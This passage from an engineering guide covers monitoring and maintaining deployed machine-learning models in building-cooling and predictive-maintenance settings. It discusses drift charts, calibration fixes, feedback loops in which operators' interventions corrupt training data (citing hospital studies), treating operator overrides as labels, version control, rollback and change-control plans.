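If daily errors vary independently around 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a threshold of 2 gives a false alarm about once every 11 months. Raising the threshold to 2.5 reduces false alarms to about one every two and a half years, but delays the signal in the example to day eight. An owner who charted all 25 of BCOOLER's predictions with a threshold of 2 could expect a false alarm about every two weeks. It is better to chart a few important predictions, or to raise the thresholds when there are many charts.

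The baseline should normally come from a period when the model worked well. Franck and colleagues note that drift-detection software often uses the average of all observations so far instead. If the error grows slowly, that average rises with it and hides part of the increase. The same can happen if engineers reset the baseline after every daily retraining.

A CUSUM signal shows that errors have grown, but not why. The engineer should diagnose the cause the same way as for an operator's report, starting with the sensors. CISA and its partner agencies also recommend defining a known good state and thresholds for safe behaviour, so that staff know when the system needs maintenance or should be restored from a backup.

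#### Correcting probabilities without retraining

Franck and colleagues developed a CUSUM chart to monitor the calibration of models that predict probabilities. A model is well calibrated if, for example, events it gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. The chart needs only the predictions and the outcomes, so an owner can use it on a vendor's model without access to the model's inner workings.

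When a model's probabilities are too extreme, a formula can sometimes correct them:

corrected probability = δ · x^γ / (δ · x^γ + (1 − x)^γ)

Here x is the model's original confidence, and δ and γ are numbers that engineers fit to past outcomes. For a network that distinguished vehicles from animals in images, Franck and colleagues found a δ of 0.89 and a γ of 0.17. With these values, a confidence of 99% becomes about 66%.

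This repair is quick and easy to reverse, but it keeps the cases in the same order. If a model ranks a healthy pump above a failing one, the healthy pump will still rank higher after the probabilities are corrected.

### How successful interventions corrupt the data

A monitoring model can look worse because operators use it well. Suppose 100 faults are coming, and the model raises 100 alerts, of which 80 are right. Operators act on them and avert 60 of the 80 faults. An engineer who compares the alerts with the faults that actually happened will get the wrong result:

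| | True performance | Performance calculated from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 100 | 100 |
| Faults | 100 coming | 40 recorded: 20 despite an alert and 20 the model missed |
| Correct alerts | 80 | 20 |
| Precision (share of alerts that were right) | 80% | 20% |
| Recall (share of faults with an alert) | 80% | 50% |

If the model trains on this log, it will learn that the readings before the 60 averted faults were harmless. The new version may then give no warning the next time those readings appear. If operators had averted all 80 faults, the model's calculated precision and recall would both have been zero.

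A model that controls equipment can also learn from misleading records. BCOOLER's networks learned what happened over the 15 minutes after each action. If an operator takes control five minutes after the model's command, the remaining ten minutes reflect the operator's choices. Engineers should mark every change of control in the log and exclude the periods that contain one from the training data.

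#### Evidence from hospitals

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh described the problem in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless...* (2019). *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) considers a hospital that replaces a risk score that already influences treatment. The new score's probabilities are wrong because it is trained on outcomes that the old score helped to change.

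Feedback can also make a false alarm look correct. Adam, Chang and colleagues simulated this in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (2020), using records from about 31,000 intensive-care stays. They assumed that if a model wrongly predicted a patient's death and the doctor believed it, the patient would receive only palliative care and die. The prediction would then look correct in the records, and the next version of the model would be trained on them.

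With each update, the simulated model raised more false alarms. Its AUC stayed about the same because the ranking of patients barely changed, even as more healthy patients passed the alarm threshold. Updating only on the latest data made the problem worse, while keeping the original training data slowed the increase. When the simulated doctors trusted the model less, false alarms generally increased more slowly. The researchers describe their simulation as a worst case.

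*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a simpler example, in which a model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital gives a form of life support only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so this patient does not receive it and dies. Retraining the model on this outcome then lowers the predicted chance of survival for similar patients even further.

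Vaid and colleagues simulated several such effects in 2023 with data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions. According to ACP Internist, a model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining. A model for predicting deaths that was created after a kidney-injury model was already in use lost 8% to 15%. Two models introduced together each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. An owner with separate models for pumps and chillers should therefore record which model's alert led to a repair.

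*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller effect for CHARTwatch, a model that a Toronto hospital has used since 2020 to predict when patients will deteriorate. The researchers reviewed 100 consecutive alerts, surveyed clinicians and used the results to simulate retraining. Each simulated retraining changed the AUC by less than 2%, though the effect added up over time.

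The difference probably depends largely on how often an alert prevents the outcome. The simulation closest to CHARTwatch's observed performance assumed that an alert saved a patient 10% of the time. In the pump example, operators averted 75% of the correctly predicted faults, because a mechanic can replace a worn bearing. University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* quotes the 2023 simulation's researchers as saying their findings are "equally applicable outside of health care settings". The effect may even be larger in predictive maintenance than in a hospital, but none of these studies measured it in maintenance.

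#### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|
| Inspect the replaced part and record its condition | Takes mechanics' time, and not every fault leaves a trace |
| Leave out alerts that no fault followed | Removes false alarms and averted faults alike |
| Use only cases in which nobody intervened | These cases may differ from the others |
| Pause interventions for a period | Allows preventable faults and leaves the maintenance team without its usual work |
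| Withhold some alerts at random | Allows some preventable faults, and needs many cases |
| Compare cases just above and below the alert threshold | Gives little information about cases far from it |

A factory should start by inspecting the parts it replaces, which gives it an advantage over a hospital. If a mechanic replaces a bearing after an alert and finds it badly worn, the engineer can record the alert as correct even though the machine never broke down. A bearing in perfect condition suggests a false alarm. The inspection takes a few minutes per repair, and nobody has to let a machine fail to check the alert.

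Leaving out doubtful cases is the easiest remedy to program. In the 2020 simulation by Adam and colleagues, dropping every new case that the model had flagged worked almost as well as removing only the wrong labels. Colacci and colleagues also found that removing patients who had an alert but no later event may help. In the pump example, however, this would remove the 20 false alarms along with the 60 averted faults. Every remaining alert would look correct, so the model could not learn to raise fewer false ones.

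In *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025) explain that engineers cannot simply rely on untreated cases to measure a model's performance, because interventions usually go to the cases with the highest risk, leaving easier or less urgent ones untreated. Statisticians can sometimes correct for this by giving some cases more weight, but only if which cases get treated depends partly on chance. The correction therefore doesn't work if staff act on every score above a fixed threshold.

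Random withholding solves this problem. Suppose the owner hides 20 of the 100 alerts, chosen at random, and 16 faults follow. The estimated precision is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 94%. But operators would have averted about 12 of those 16 faults, so this method is acceptable only for cheap, harmless faults. Chen and colleagues make the result of such a trial more precise by also using the treated cases, weighted by estimates of what would have happened without treatment. Their method still requires a randomised trial.

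*Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) uses the alert threshold to measure the effect of an intervention without withholding alerts. If the threshold is 70, machines that score 69 and 71 should be nearly alike, but only those that score 71 are inspected. The difference in their later faults shows the effect of the inspection. The method can also handle models that change during the study, but it fails if people can adjust the inputs to push a machine over the threshold.

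Interventions can set off a drift chart too. If operators avert 60 faults instead of 40, the precision in the log falls from 40% to 20%, although the model hasn't changed. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) shows that a suitable CUSUM chart can work despite interventions if either the bias they cause stays constant over time or treated and untreated cases with the same recorded readings are otherwise comparable. An owner should therefore note on the chart when operators receive new training or a new procedure.

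### When overrides can serve as training labels

An override rejects the model's choice and often supplies another one, but it isn't always a correct label, because operators make mistakes too. In the earlier example with 10,000 recommendations, only 50 of the operator's 248 overrides, or about 20%, were right. If engineers trained the model on all 248, about four out of five would teach it the operator's error.

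The operator's acceptances are no more reliable as labels. They include fifty wrong recommendations, which the operator may have accepted because of automation bias. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* that once a model influences decisions, the collected labels no longer separate human errors from machine errors. With repeated updates, the model can end up predicting its own earlier outputs.

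An override is a good training label when separate evidence supports it:

- A technician later finds the closed valve that the operator suspected.
- A second sensor shows that the model used a false reading.
- Two experienced people who have not seen the operator's decision review the case and make the same choice.
- The override applies a rule that the owner has approved, such as keeping a laboratory colder during an experiment.

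When a model breaks a rule that an engineer can write in one line, it is usually better to add the rule as a constraint than to retrain. The model might need hundreds of examples to learn the rule, and it could still break it in an unusual situation.

A good result after an override does not prove that the override was needed. If an operator lowers the setpoint from 9 to 8 °C and nobody complains about the heat, the offices might have been comfortable at 9 °C too. To find out, the engineer can leave the model's setpoint in place on similar days when a mistake would do no harm, and compare the results.

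Unconfirmed overrides still help engineers choose what to investigate. Each month, an engineer could review all overrides marked "unsafe" and a random 20 of the others, along with 20 acceptances in case operators overlooked a fault. Luo and colleagues list direct human feedback as a possible future improvement to BCOOLER, so the BCOOLER trials don't show how well it would work.

### Approving an update and undoing it

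Repairing a model can fix one fault and cause another. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) warn that updating a clinical model with new data is necessary but may introduce new risks. An updated model therefore needs to be tested on more than a replay of the reported event.

An improvement on average can hide a large loss for one group. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) studied a hospital model that gained access to laboratory results. The system raised alerts for the 20% of patients with the highest scores. In one experiment, the model caught more of the admitted patients who had results, but among those without results, the share it caught fell by 72% to 80% in all five racial groups. For patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, the share fell from 6.3% to 0.7%.

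Keeping the original model unchanged and adding a separate term for the laboratory results did not solve the problem. Patients without results stayed in the same order relative to one another, but patients with results moved ahead of them and took the limited number of alerts. Changing the alert list rather than the model largely prevented the loss.

The same could happen in a factory that fits vibration sensors to half its pumps and inspects the 20 highest-ranked pumps each week. Pumps without sensors might disappear from the top 20 even though they fail as often as before. Engineers should compare the old and new models separately for pumps with and without sensors, and could reserve some inspections for those without.

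#### Version control

Each release should have one version number covering everything that affects the model's behaviour: the trained network, its code, the constraints, the data checks and the exact training data. The release record should also list who approved the release and which fault reports it addresses. If the campus changed a constraint and retrained the model on the same day, engineers could then undo either change and keep the other.

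Engineers should add a test for every fault they repair. For the frozen flow meter, the test is a short recording of the fault that each new version of the model must handle correctly before release. After two years, the campus might have 60 such recordings, and a computer can run them all in minutes. Engineers should keep some of them out of the training data, because a model trained on every test case can pass without performing any better in new situations.

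#### Rollback

Rollback means returning to an earlier version. The owner should keep at least the last version that worked well, ready to run, and decide in advance what will trigger a rollback. On the campus, the trigger could be a CUSUM signal or two unexplained fallbacks in the two weeks after a release.

The earlier model is not always safe to restore. If a technician has recalibrated a sensor since that model was last used, the model is still fitted to the old readings. The plant should then go back to the old rules, which also need checking if they use the same sensor. If a model retrains daily and the bad readings that caused a fault remain in its training data, the next retraining can reproduce the fault. Engineers have to pause retraining until they have cleaned the data. After a serious incident, they must also preserve the evidence before changing anything.

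#### Updates from a vendor

When the model comes from a vendor, the owner may only be able to limit it or switch it off, not repair it. The owner should send the vendor the version number, the logged inputs and the result of the replay, because a complaint that "the AI chose a bad setpoint" contains little information that helps find the fault. CISA and its partners say vendors should report any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, as well as ordinary security flaws.

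The contract should prevent the vendor from changing the model without notice. Otherwise an engineer investigating an operator's report of strange behaviour may test a different version from the one the operator used. The owner also needs time to test each update and the right to refuse it without losing vendor support for the old version.

### Predetermined change control plans

Full approval for every retraining would be impractical for a model like BCOOLER, which has a new version each day. The FDA faces a similar problem with medical devices. Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan with a device. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one.

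The FDA's guidance for devices with AI, finalised in December 2024, asks manufacturers for a plan that describes the planned changes, sets out how they will develop, test and release them, and assesses the benefits and risks. The device must keep its intended use. For example, a manufacturer could plan to retrain a sepsis model on data from recent patients, with minimum results for each age group, but could not use the plan to turn it into a model for heart attacks.

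Industrial owners are free to adopt the idea without a regulator. A plan for the office campus might look like this:

| Change | Conditions | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Daily retraining | Same design, inputs and constraints; passes all data checks, unit tests and recorded faults | Automatic |
| Retraining after a sensor recalibration or chiller cleaning | Corrected archive, then three days in shadow mode | Engineer on duty |
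| Changed constraint | Replay of one year of readings, and agreement from the operators | Ana Ruiz |
| New inputs, a wider setpoint range or more authority | Outside the plan: repeat the staged tests | Ana Ruiz, after a new live trial |

Small automatic updates can add up to a large change. If each daily version may score up to 1% worse than the previous day's, the model could be about 35% worse after a month without failing the test. The campus should compare every new version with both the previous day's version and the one that passed the last live trial. Operators need a briefing when the accumulated changes alter what they see on the screen, even if no single update seemed worth mentioning.
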